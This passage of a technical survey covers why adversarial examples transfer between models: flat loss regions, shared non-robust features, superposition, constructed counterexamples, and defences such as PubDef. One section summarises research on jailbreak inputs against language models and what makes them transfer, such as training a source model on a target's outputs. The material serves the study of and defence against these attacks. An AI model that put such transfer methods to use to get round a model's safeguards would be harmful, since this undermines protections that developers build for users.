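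S and V are useful mainly for comparing models of the same type. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool. R cannot be computed for a random forest, because its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Attacks made on other models still fooled the forests, because some of their trees were sensitive to tiny changes. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where an attack could change at most 30 of 5,000 features and so did not affect many of the trees.

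### Do wider regions in the source help?

Strong regularisation changes a model in many ways, so its benefit is not direct evidence that broad regions transfer better. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues came closer to testing this on ImageNet in *LGV* (2022). They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for a few more epochs (passes through the data) at a high, constant learning rate, so that its weights (internal parameters) kept moving instead of settling. They saved the weights four times per epoch, and their attack used a different saved network at each step.

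In a test on 2,000 images, the method greatly improved transfer to eight separately trained networks. The table shows the misclassification rate for four of those networks.

| Target | Attack on the original ResNet-50 | Attack on the saved networks |
|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 95.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 69.3% |
| VGG-19 | 16.6% | 67.8% |
| Inception v3 | 5.3% | 25.3% |

Gubri and colleagues attribute part of the gain to flatness. A network is in a flat region of weight space if small changes to its weights hardly affect its loss. When they moved the original network's weights by a distance of 100 in random directions, its loss rose by 6.67 on average. When they did the same to a network that used the average of the saved weights, its loss rose by only 0.40.

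Because flatness in weight space does not by itself imply flatness in image space, the researchers also mapped the loss in planes through an original image, an adversarial example for the original network and one for the saved networks, and averaged the maps over 500 images. The original network's loss had a sharp peak near its adversarial example, while the saved networks' loss had a wide one. The loss of a target ResNet-50 was similar in shape to the saved networks' loss but slightly shifted. An example at the top of a wide peak still causes a high loss after such a shift, while one on a narrow peak may not.

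This is good evidence for a limited version of the breadth claim, that when two models' losses have roughly the same form, a broader peak in the source model's loss allows adversarial examples to transfer despite a larger mismatch. However, the maps show only the height of the loss in two dimensions, not how many adversarial directions there are or whether the whole misclassified region is connected.

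Flatness also cannot fully explain transfer. The individual saved networks were flatter than the original, but adversarial examples made on them transferred less well than those made on the full collection. The averaged network was the flattest measured, and its adversarial examples fooled the other ResNet-50 on 84.9% of images but Inception v3 on only 12.2%. Adding random noise to its weights helped less than using the saved networks, so the directions in which training moved the weights also mattered. These directions partly carried over between training runs. Applying directions from one run to the averaged network from another improved transfer by an average of 8.6 percentage points over random directions.

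Similarity between models also still matters, since attacks built on the same saved networks fooled another ResNet-50 on nearly every image but Inception v3 on only about a quarter.

### Features that people do not use

None of this explains why separately trained networks resemble one another at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the resemblance comes from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

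E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

E[min over r of y · f(x + r)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. For example, a faint texture is non-robust if it helps identify cats but an attacker can erase or reverse it without visibly changing the picture. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a network from using such features. If two networks learn the same ones, an attack that reverses them should fool both.

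To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another label, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary trained network classify the dog as a cat.
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

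One version assigned the new labels at random, and the other used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, was labeled a "cat". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
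| Altered images, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule's 43.7% is lower than the random version's score but more convincing. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content of the pictures would call every real dog a cat and get almost everything wrong, so the 43.7% must come from the perturbations. In the random version, slight traces of visible features could have contributed a little accuracy.

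The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of one training run. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second would not have learned anything about real cats from them. The result is also compatible with the tiny cosine similarities between models' gradients on ImageNet, because a perturbation may consist largely of patterns specific to one network and still contain some that occur in real images, which are the only possible source of the test accuracy.

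To look for a link with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues then trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned to classify ordinary images more accurately from this dataset were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. We would expect this if the networks share features, but it is a correlation across only five kinds. A network that resembles a ResNet-50 for some other reason might both learn more from the ResNet-50's perturbations and be fooled by them more easily. Other researchers have made perturbations that do not transfer, and found that a network cannot learn a good classifier from them.

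### Shared features and broad regions

Shared features compete with the claim that breadth alone explains transfer, but they do not compete with broad regions themselves. Ilyas and colleagues' own mathematical model has both. It has two classes of points that follow bell curves with opposite centres, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier gives x the label

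sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

This is a linear score with weights Σ⁻¹μ, so its boundary is flat. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the points hardly vary.

In a two-dimensional example, the classes are centred at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.001. The first coordinate alone identifies 84% of points correctly. The second differs much less between the classes, but it varies so little within each class that it identifies 99.9%. The weights are 1 and 100, so the boundary is only 0.11 from each centre, although the two centres are about 2 apart. An attacker can cross it with a small change to the second coordinate.

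Two models trained on separate samples of these points would both learn weights close to 1 and 100, so their gradients would be nearly parallel and their adversarial examples would transfer. Each model's adversarial region is broad because the boundary is flat, and the two regions align because both models use the same feature. This resembles boundary tilting, except that the tilt here improves accuracy instead of resulting from overfitting. It also agrees with the earlier finding that trained networks get much of their accuracy from the directions in which they are most vulnerable.

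A useful feature could be a complicated, curved function of the pixels, so shared features do not guarantee that adversarial examples occupy broad regions. Some adversarial examples may not exploit useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues say their results do not rule out other causes.

### Features that share dimensions

A more recent explanation draws on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. This works because only a few features are active in a typical input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension. The paper remarked that superposition could "arguably predict" transfer, but was hesitant about how much superposition contributes in practice.

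Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments. Suppose a feature has direction f, and m other features have directions f₁ to f_m that are slightly tilted toward it. An attacker who raises each of the others by a small amount δᵢ changes the network's reading of the first feature by

δ₁(f · f₁) + … + δ_m(f · f_m)

Each term can be negligible while the sum is large, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, but with features in place of pixels.

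Their small networks compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. The researchers trained 30 networks on inputs with different shares of active features, and attacked each with a perturbation 10% as long as a typical input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples reduced both vulnerability and superposition. The resulting networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

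The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in one. Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet ResNet18s that other researchers had trained to different levels of robustness. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to represent its internal activity using a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

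These experiments concern the vulnerability of single networks, so they do not explain why two networks would share adversarial examples. Superposition alone does not guarantee transfer, because in the linear networks described earlier, transfer depended on whether separate networks arranged their features the same way.

### Language models and models that read images

Studies of language models also point to similarity between models, though the attacks here are instead inputs that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that such an input is more likely to work on a second model if it works strongly on the first and if the two models represent inputs in similar ways. These factors resemble overshoot and alignment in image classifiers. When the researchers trained a source model on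 a target's harmless answers, transfer improved. They also warn that weak methods of judging whether an attack has succeeded make transfer look much more common than it is.

Models adapted from the same original are an especially favourable case. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the original model's internal activity predicts which attacks will work on an unseen adapted version. For versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the accuracy of these predictions settled at around 75% or higher from about the fifteenth layer onward.

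Gupta and colleagues distinguish similar behaviour from similar representations. In their example of two networks with rotated representations, described earlier, the second network's weights compensate for the rotation, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly, but an attack on the internal representation usually does not.

In this example, the two networks' adversarial regions in representation space are also equally broad, because rotation does not change a region's size, shape or distance from the original point. The regions differ only in orientation, which is enough to stop transfer.

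Trained networks behaved similarly. The researchers trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. Internal-layer perturbations fooled the networks used to make them but were much less effective on others. They transferred best at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. A larger perturbation budget strengthened the attacks on the networks used to make them but did not improve transfer. It should have improved transfer if the networks' gradients were even moderately aligned.

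Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. Earlier work had shown that text attacks can transfer, but their own attacks on the numerical vectors that a model receives in place of text almost always failed on other models of the same width.

This may explain why adversarial images transfer readily between classifiers but, in two earlier studies, did not seem to transfer between vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Many of these models convert a picture into vectors and feed them to an existing language model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the picture then acts more like a change to the language model's internal representation than like ordinary input.

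To test this, they made text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on the other 14 models in a set of 16. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some sign that attacks transferred better between models built on the same language model, but sharing the component that processes images made little or no difference. Adversarial images could also transfer, but only between models that represented images as vectors with closely matching geometry.

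The results for language models are success rates and measures of similarity, which provide little information about the shape of the adversarial regions. That shape is also hard to define for text, because a prompt is a sequence of separate words, with no continuous path from one prompt to the next and no agreed equivalent of a small ℓ2 distance. The vectors inside a model do form a continuous space, so researchers could in principle count adversarial directions there, as they have for images.

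## When do adversarial examples fail to transfer?

Transfer depends on how similar two models are, so it should fail between some pairs. Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset on which it fails even though both models are accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples. They had hypothesized that examples made for one such model transfer to any other that is accurate on the same task and also vulnerable, and they derived conditions under which a form of this hypothesis holds for simple models. If it held in general, keeping a model's parameters secret would give no protection, because only a model that resists white-box attacks could resist transferred ones.

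### Moving images toward the other class's average

The conditions concern a perturbation that depends on the data but not on any model. Take two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with average images μ₊ and μ₋, and let

δ = ½(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here δ is half the difference between the average image of the +1 class and that of the −1 class. The attacker moves +1 images in the direction −δ and −1 images in the direction +δ, and a step of length ‖δ‖ takes both averages to their midpoint. If a linear classifier's boundary passes close to this midpoint, a slightly longer step puts both averages on the wrong side, however far the boundary is tilted from perpendicular to δ. Two linear classifiers with quite different weights can therefore share this perturbation. When the boundary is strongly tilted, though, the perturbation is many times longer than the shortest adversarial change.

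Other models turn the image into a list of features, φ(x), and apply a linear score to those, w·φ(x) + b. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. The same reasoning then applies to the average features of each class, with δ_φ as half their difference, provided that a step along δ in the image moves the features mostly along δ_φ. Tramèr and colleagues split the movement into two perpendicular parts:

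φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α·δ_φ + β·δ_φ^⊥

The vector δ_φ^⊥ is perpendicular to δ_φ and has the same length. If Δ is the cosine of the angle between w and δ_φ, and y is the correct label, the perturbation fools the model on at least some inputs when Δ is much larger than the model's error rate and, on average,

−yα ≥ 1 + |β| · (1 − Δ)/Δ

The 1 stands for the step to the midpoint, and the last term allows for sideways movement that might cancel it. (The paper's fraction is too small. A unit vector with a component of Δ in one direction can have a component of up to √(1 − Δ²) in a perpendicular one, not just 1 − Δ. For the quadratic model below, where Δ is 0.51, the correct factor is 1.69 instead of 0.96.)

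On MNIST 3s and 7s, a step of ℓ2 length 4 left the digits easy to read, although some showed a faint trace of another digit. The quadratic model in the table uses products of pixel pairs as well as single pixels.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Meets the condition as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
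| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Since the attack uses no model, its success on all four models must come from a weakness that training on this data tends to produce. Every linear or quadratic model that Tramèr and colleagues found without a positive Δ had low accuracy. They concluded that any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model for this task share adversarial examples. The corrected factor puts the guarantee for quadratic models in doubt, but the measured accuracies do not depend on it.

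The same kind of shift also worked on Android apps. Changing an average of fewer than ten of 1,000 features cut accuracy to 65% for a linear malware detector and 72% for a neural network.

### Two pixels that only one model can use

For the counterexample, Tramèr and colleagues began with a linear and a quadratic model trained on ordinary images of 3s and 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and gradient attacks of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. This pattern matches the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

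Suppose the two pixels have values p and q, each either 1 or −1. The two values are equal in every 7 and opposite in every 3. A linear model can only add multiples of p and q. If both possible pairs for each digit are equally common, that sum averages zero for 3s and for 7s, so the linear model still has to rely on the digit's strokes. A quadratic model can use the product pq, which is 1 for every 7 and −1 for every 3.

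After training on these images, both models were still easy to fool, but attacks on one did not transfer to the other. An attack on the linear model alters the strokes and hardly affects pq. Reversing the sign of one centre pixel changes pq from 1 to −1 and fools the quadratic model, but that pixel has little effect on the linear model. (The paper describes flipping the sign of both pixels, which would leave the product unchanged.) An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models, as with two flat boundaries whose gradients are perpendicular.

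These adversarial regions are broad, not isolated pockets. If the quadratic model's score is exactly pq, the model misclassifies a 7 whenever p and q have opposite signs, whatever the values of the other 782 pixels. The linear model's errors fill a half-space. The attacks fail to transfer because the two models use different features.

The dataset is artificial, but there is some evidence of similar failures on real images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares networks that learned from CIFAR-10 in different ways, such as classifying labelled images, filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise. When each pixel could change by at most 4/255, adversarial examples made for networks trained one way hardly transferred to networks trained another way.

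*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that attacks on a model's confidence transfer weakly. It measures the chance that a model is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. The attacks lowered that chance by 0.44 to 0.51 on the models they were made for, but by only 0.006 to 0.024 on average on three others. The test used only two source models and did not measure whether the answers changed.

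### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Networks trained in the same way on the same data also make some errors that they do not share. Most of the errors that Tramèr and colleagues found by convex optimisation were of this kind, and later researchers looked for such errors deliberately.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 while using ten others, trained from different random seeds, as a check. The attack looks for a small change that lowers the sum

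loss of the attacked network on the wrong label + average loss of the other ten on the correct label

A low sum means that the attacked network assigns the image the chosen wrong label while the other ten still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then tested the resulting images on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used in the attack.

| Budget | Attack | Chosen label on attacked network | Chosen label on new network |
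|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Modified attack | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Modified attack | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The last column leaves out any images that the new network gave some other wrong label.

Flat boundaries could produce this result even if the networks were very similar. Suppose all the boundaries are at distance 1 from an image and any two networks' gradients have a cosine of 0.8. The attacker can take the attacked network's gradient, remove the part that lies in the span of the other ten gradients, and step along what is left. A step of about 2.1 then crosses the attacked network's boundary while moving parallel to the other ten boundaries. This direction has a cosine of only about 0.04 with a new network's gradient, because the removed part contained almost everything the new network's gradient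 shares with the attacked network's. Fooling the new network would therefore take a step of about 24.

In this calculation, the inputs that only the attacked network misclassifies fill a broad, connected wedge between flat boundaries, so an adversarial example's failure to transfer is not evidence that it lies in an isolated pocket.

Nakkiran also repeated the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on perturbed images with wrong labels. A network trained with ordinary PGD perturbations under the ℓ∞ budget was 23.7% accurate on normal test images. Accuracy fell to 2.5% with the modified perturbations, which did not transfer, because the network had learned to match the visible objects with their wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this strengthens the link between useful features and transfer, since the network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that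 did not transfer.

In another experiment, Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on images that were almost entirely black or white, with 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task, where black and white differ by 2. The ResNet18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Overfitting had moved the network's boundary close to the data, as Tanay and Griffin had hypothesised it would in deep networks.

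*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that fools some chosen models and protects others, by raising the loss of the first group and lowering that of the second. The perturbation budget was large, at 32 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack on a ResNet50 succeeded on 99.61% of images and also fooled a VGG16 on 74.78%. Protecting the VGG16 cut its rate to 1.24% and left the ResNet50's at 99.55%. On ImageNet, protection cut the VGG16's error rate from 50.28% to 0.58%. A large perturbation can therefore fool one network without fooling another, even when ordinary attacks of the same size often transfer.

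Protection was weaker when the attacker had to use a substitute for the protected network. With a retrained copy of the VGG16, the error rate was 5.75% on CIFAR-10 and 26.34% on ImageNet. These figures may still be flattering, because the researchers say they reset only the copy's last layer before retraining it.

Neither study measured the space around its adversarial examples, so neither can show directly whether they lie in pockets. But one of Wang and colleagues' results counts against small, scattered pockets. They made perturbations on one network and trained classifiers to predict, from the perturbation alone, whether it would fool both of two other models, only one or neither. When each image class had its own classifier, the predictions were 91% to 92% accurate. If the errors made by only one model lay in different places around each image, the perturbation alone would give little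 indication of which models it would fool.

### Small budgets and adversarial training

Ordinary attacks also fail to transfer when the perturbation budget is too small given how well the models' gradients align. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 500 ImageNet-style images that every model classified correctly. With a budget of 4/255, PGD fooled an undefended ResNet-50 every time but fooled three other undefended networks on only 2.8% of images on average. The best of six attacks designed for transfer reached 14.3%. With a budget of 16/255, PGD reached 6.2% and the best transfer attack reached 71.9%, so the direction of the perturbation matters even at the larger size.

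Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, could prevent transfer by moving the target model's decision boundary, but in early experiments it moved the boundary too little. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarially training the target increased the average gap between the source's and target's boundaries in the adversarial direction from 0.32 to 0.63. The source's boundary was 1.64 from the input, so a step of 2.27 would cross both boundaries in an average case, well below the allowed maximum of 5.

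Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST networks give a similar picture:

| FGSM examples made for | Error rate of the original network | Error rate of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The adversarially trained network made slightly more errors on examples made for the original network than on examples made for itself, so its own gradient was no longer a better guide to its errors than the other network's. Tramèr and colleagues call this gradient masking, meaning that training damages the gradient attackers follow but leaves the boundary in roughly the same place. The trained network's boundary may still be somewhat farther from the inputs, which would fit the difference between 19.6% and 40.9%, but the two sets of examples also differ.

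More recent adversarial training is more effective. In the 2026 tests at 4/255, examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained one on only 0.4% of images, while attacking the trained network directly succeeded on 32.2%. Gradient masking cannot explain the low transfer rate, because the attack that used the network's own gradient worked far better. Examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6% of images. Examples made on robust networks can transfer well when larger perturbations are allowed. PGD examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer at 16/255 fooled undefended networks on 78.5% of images on average.

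A network trained only on its own single-step attacks can reduce its loss by distorting its gradient so that the attacks become weak. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) addresses this masking by also using adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, which the network being trained cannot weaken. Training batches alternate between the network's own examples and those from the fixed networks. The method made networks much more robust to every attack transferred from networks held out of training, but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

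Newer attacks have largely overcome these defences. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports success rates of about 90% to 96% against three networks trained this way.

Another option is to reduce gradient alignment directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a company that releases a public version of a private model. Fine-tuning the public version to have different gradients from the private model made transferred attacks less effective, as long as the attacker did not train further substitute models.

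### PubDef and attacks from public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PUBDEF* to defend against a narrower threat, in which the attacker can use any public model as a source but cannot train a new one or query the target repeatedly. They combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms to get 264 transfer attacks for each dataset.

PubDef trains a network on ordinary images and on PGD examples made from a few public models. To choose these source models, it groups public models by whether they were trained normally, against ℓ∞ attacks, against ℓ2 attacks, or against image corruption such as noise, and takes one from each group. For ImageNet, it leaves out the ℓ2 group because few such models were available. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and under the most successful of the 264 attacks.

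| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best standard adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

A white-box PGD attack with enough steps still reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. PubDef and the ordinary public models are all accurate and all vulnerable to direct attacks, yet few of the public models' adversarial examples fool PubDef. This makes PubDef a counterexample on real images, those of CIFAR-10, to Tramèr and colleagues' hypothesis. PubDef still misclassifies points close to the images, but attacks on the public models mostly don't reach those points.

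PubDef also resisted attacks it had not seen in training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against the worst of the four attacks used in training and 88.6% against the worst of all 264. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that the attacks share a low-dimensional subspace that a handful of examples could cover.

To test this, they compared the perturbations that the 264 attacks made for each CIFAR-10 image. The average cosine similarity between perturbations was 0.23 for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 0.24 for models trained against ℓ2 attacks, and only 0.04 for normally trained models. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation in each of the first two groups. But each of those groups had only 44 perturbations per image, from 11 attacks on four models, so the perturbations could not span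 more than 44 dimensions. A shared subspace is plausible for the robust source models, but it does not explain why PubDef also resisted unseen attacks from normally trained ones.

The choice of source models had a large effect. Leaving the ℓ2 model out of training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under the best attack from 88.6% to 60.1%, and leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it to 56.9%. Adding more models from groups already included raised this accuracy by only about one percentage point.

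Defences that clean an image before classification are meant to work without retraining the classifier. *MAPE* (2026) trains such a defence on adversarial examples from several source models and reuses it with different classifiers. But cleaning methods can share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a single diffusion-based method, which removes perturbations by adding noise and then denoising the image. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, their examples got past eight other cleaning methods, including simple filters and JPEG compression, 80.4% of the time on average. All of the methods fed the same ResNet-50, so the result concerns similarity between the cleaning methods, not between classifiers.

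### Can testing cover every transferred attack?

A developer who wants to measure the risk of transfer must choose source models without knowing which ones attackers will use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that complete testing is probably infeasible because it would require finding every overlap between the target's adversarial regions and those of all possible source models. For each pair of models, the developer would also have to measure the three factors that Demontis and colleagues linked to transfer: the target's gradient size, gradient alignment and the variability of the source's loss.

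This is an argument from earlier work, not an experimental result. It relies partly on the claim that higher-dimensional subspaces are more likely to intersect, which does not hold for unrelated subspaces as small as those measured on MNIST. Cox and Bunzel also cite a proof that fitting a one-class SVM to data with outliers is computationally hard, but that is a different problem, so the proof does not establish that transfer testing is hard.

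Cox and Bunzel propose testing with some source models that are similar to the target and some that are not. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks' internal activity relates the same images to one another and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, so they suggest choosing at least one source above about 0.55 and one below about 0.35, and preferably five or more in total. A regression model would then estimate the overall risk. They did not test the proposal, but PubDef's results give some support for using varied sources, since leaving out a whole group of models mattered far more than adding similar ones.

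Testing a model only with direct attacks can also miss its vulnerability to transferred examples. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) studied models that read marks on ballots. A ResNet20 had a perfect robustness score on physical ballots against black-box attacks that queried it directly. But when the researchers tested eight models on adversarial examples made for one another, no model was completely robust, including the ResNet20.
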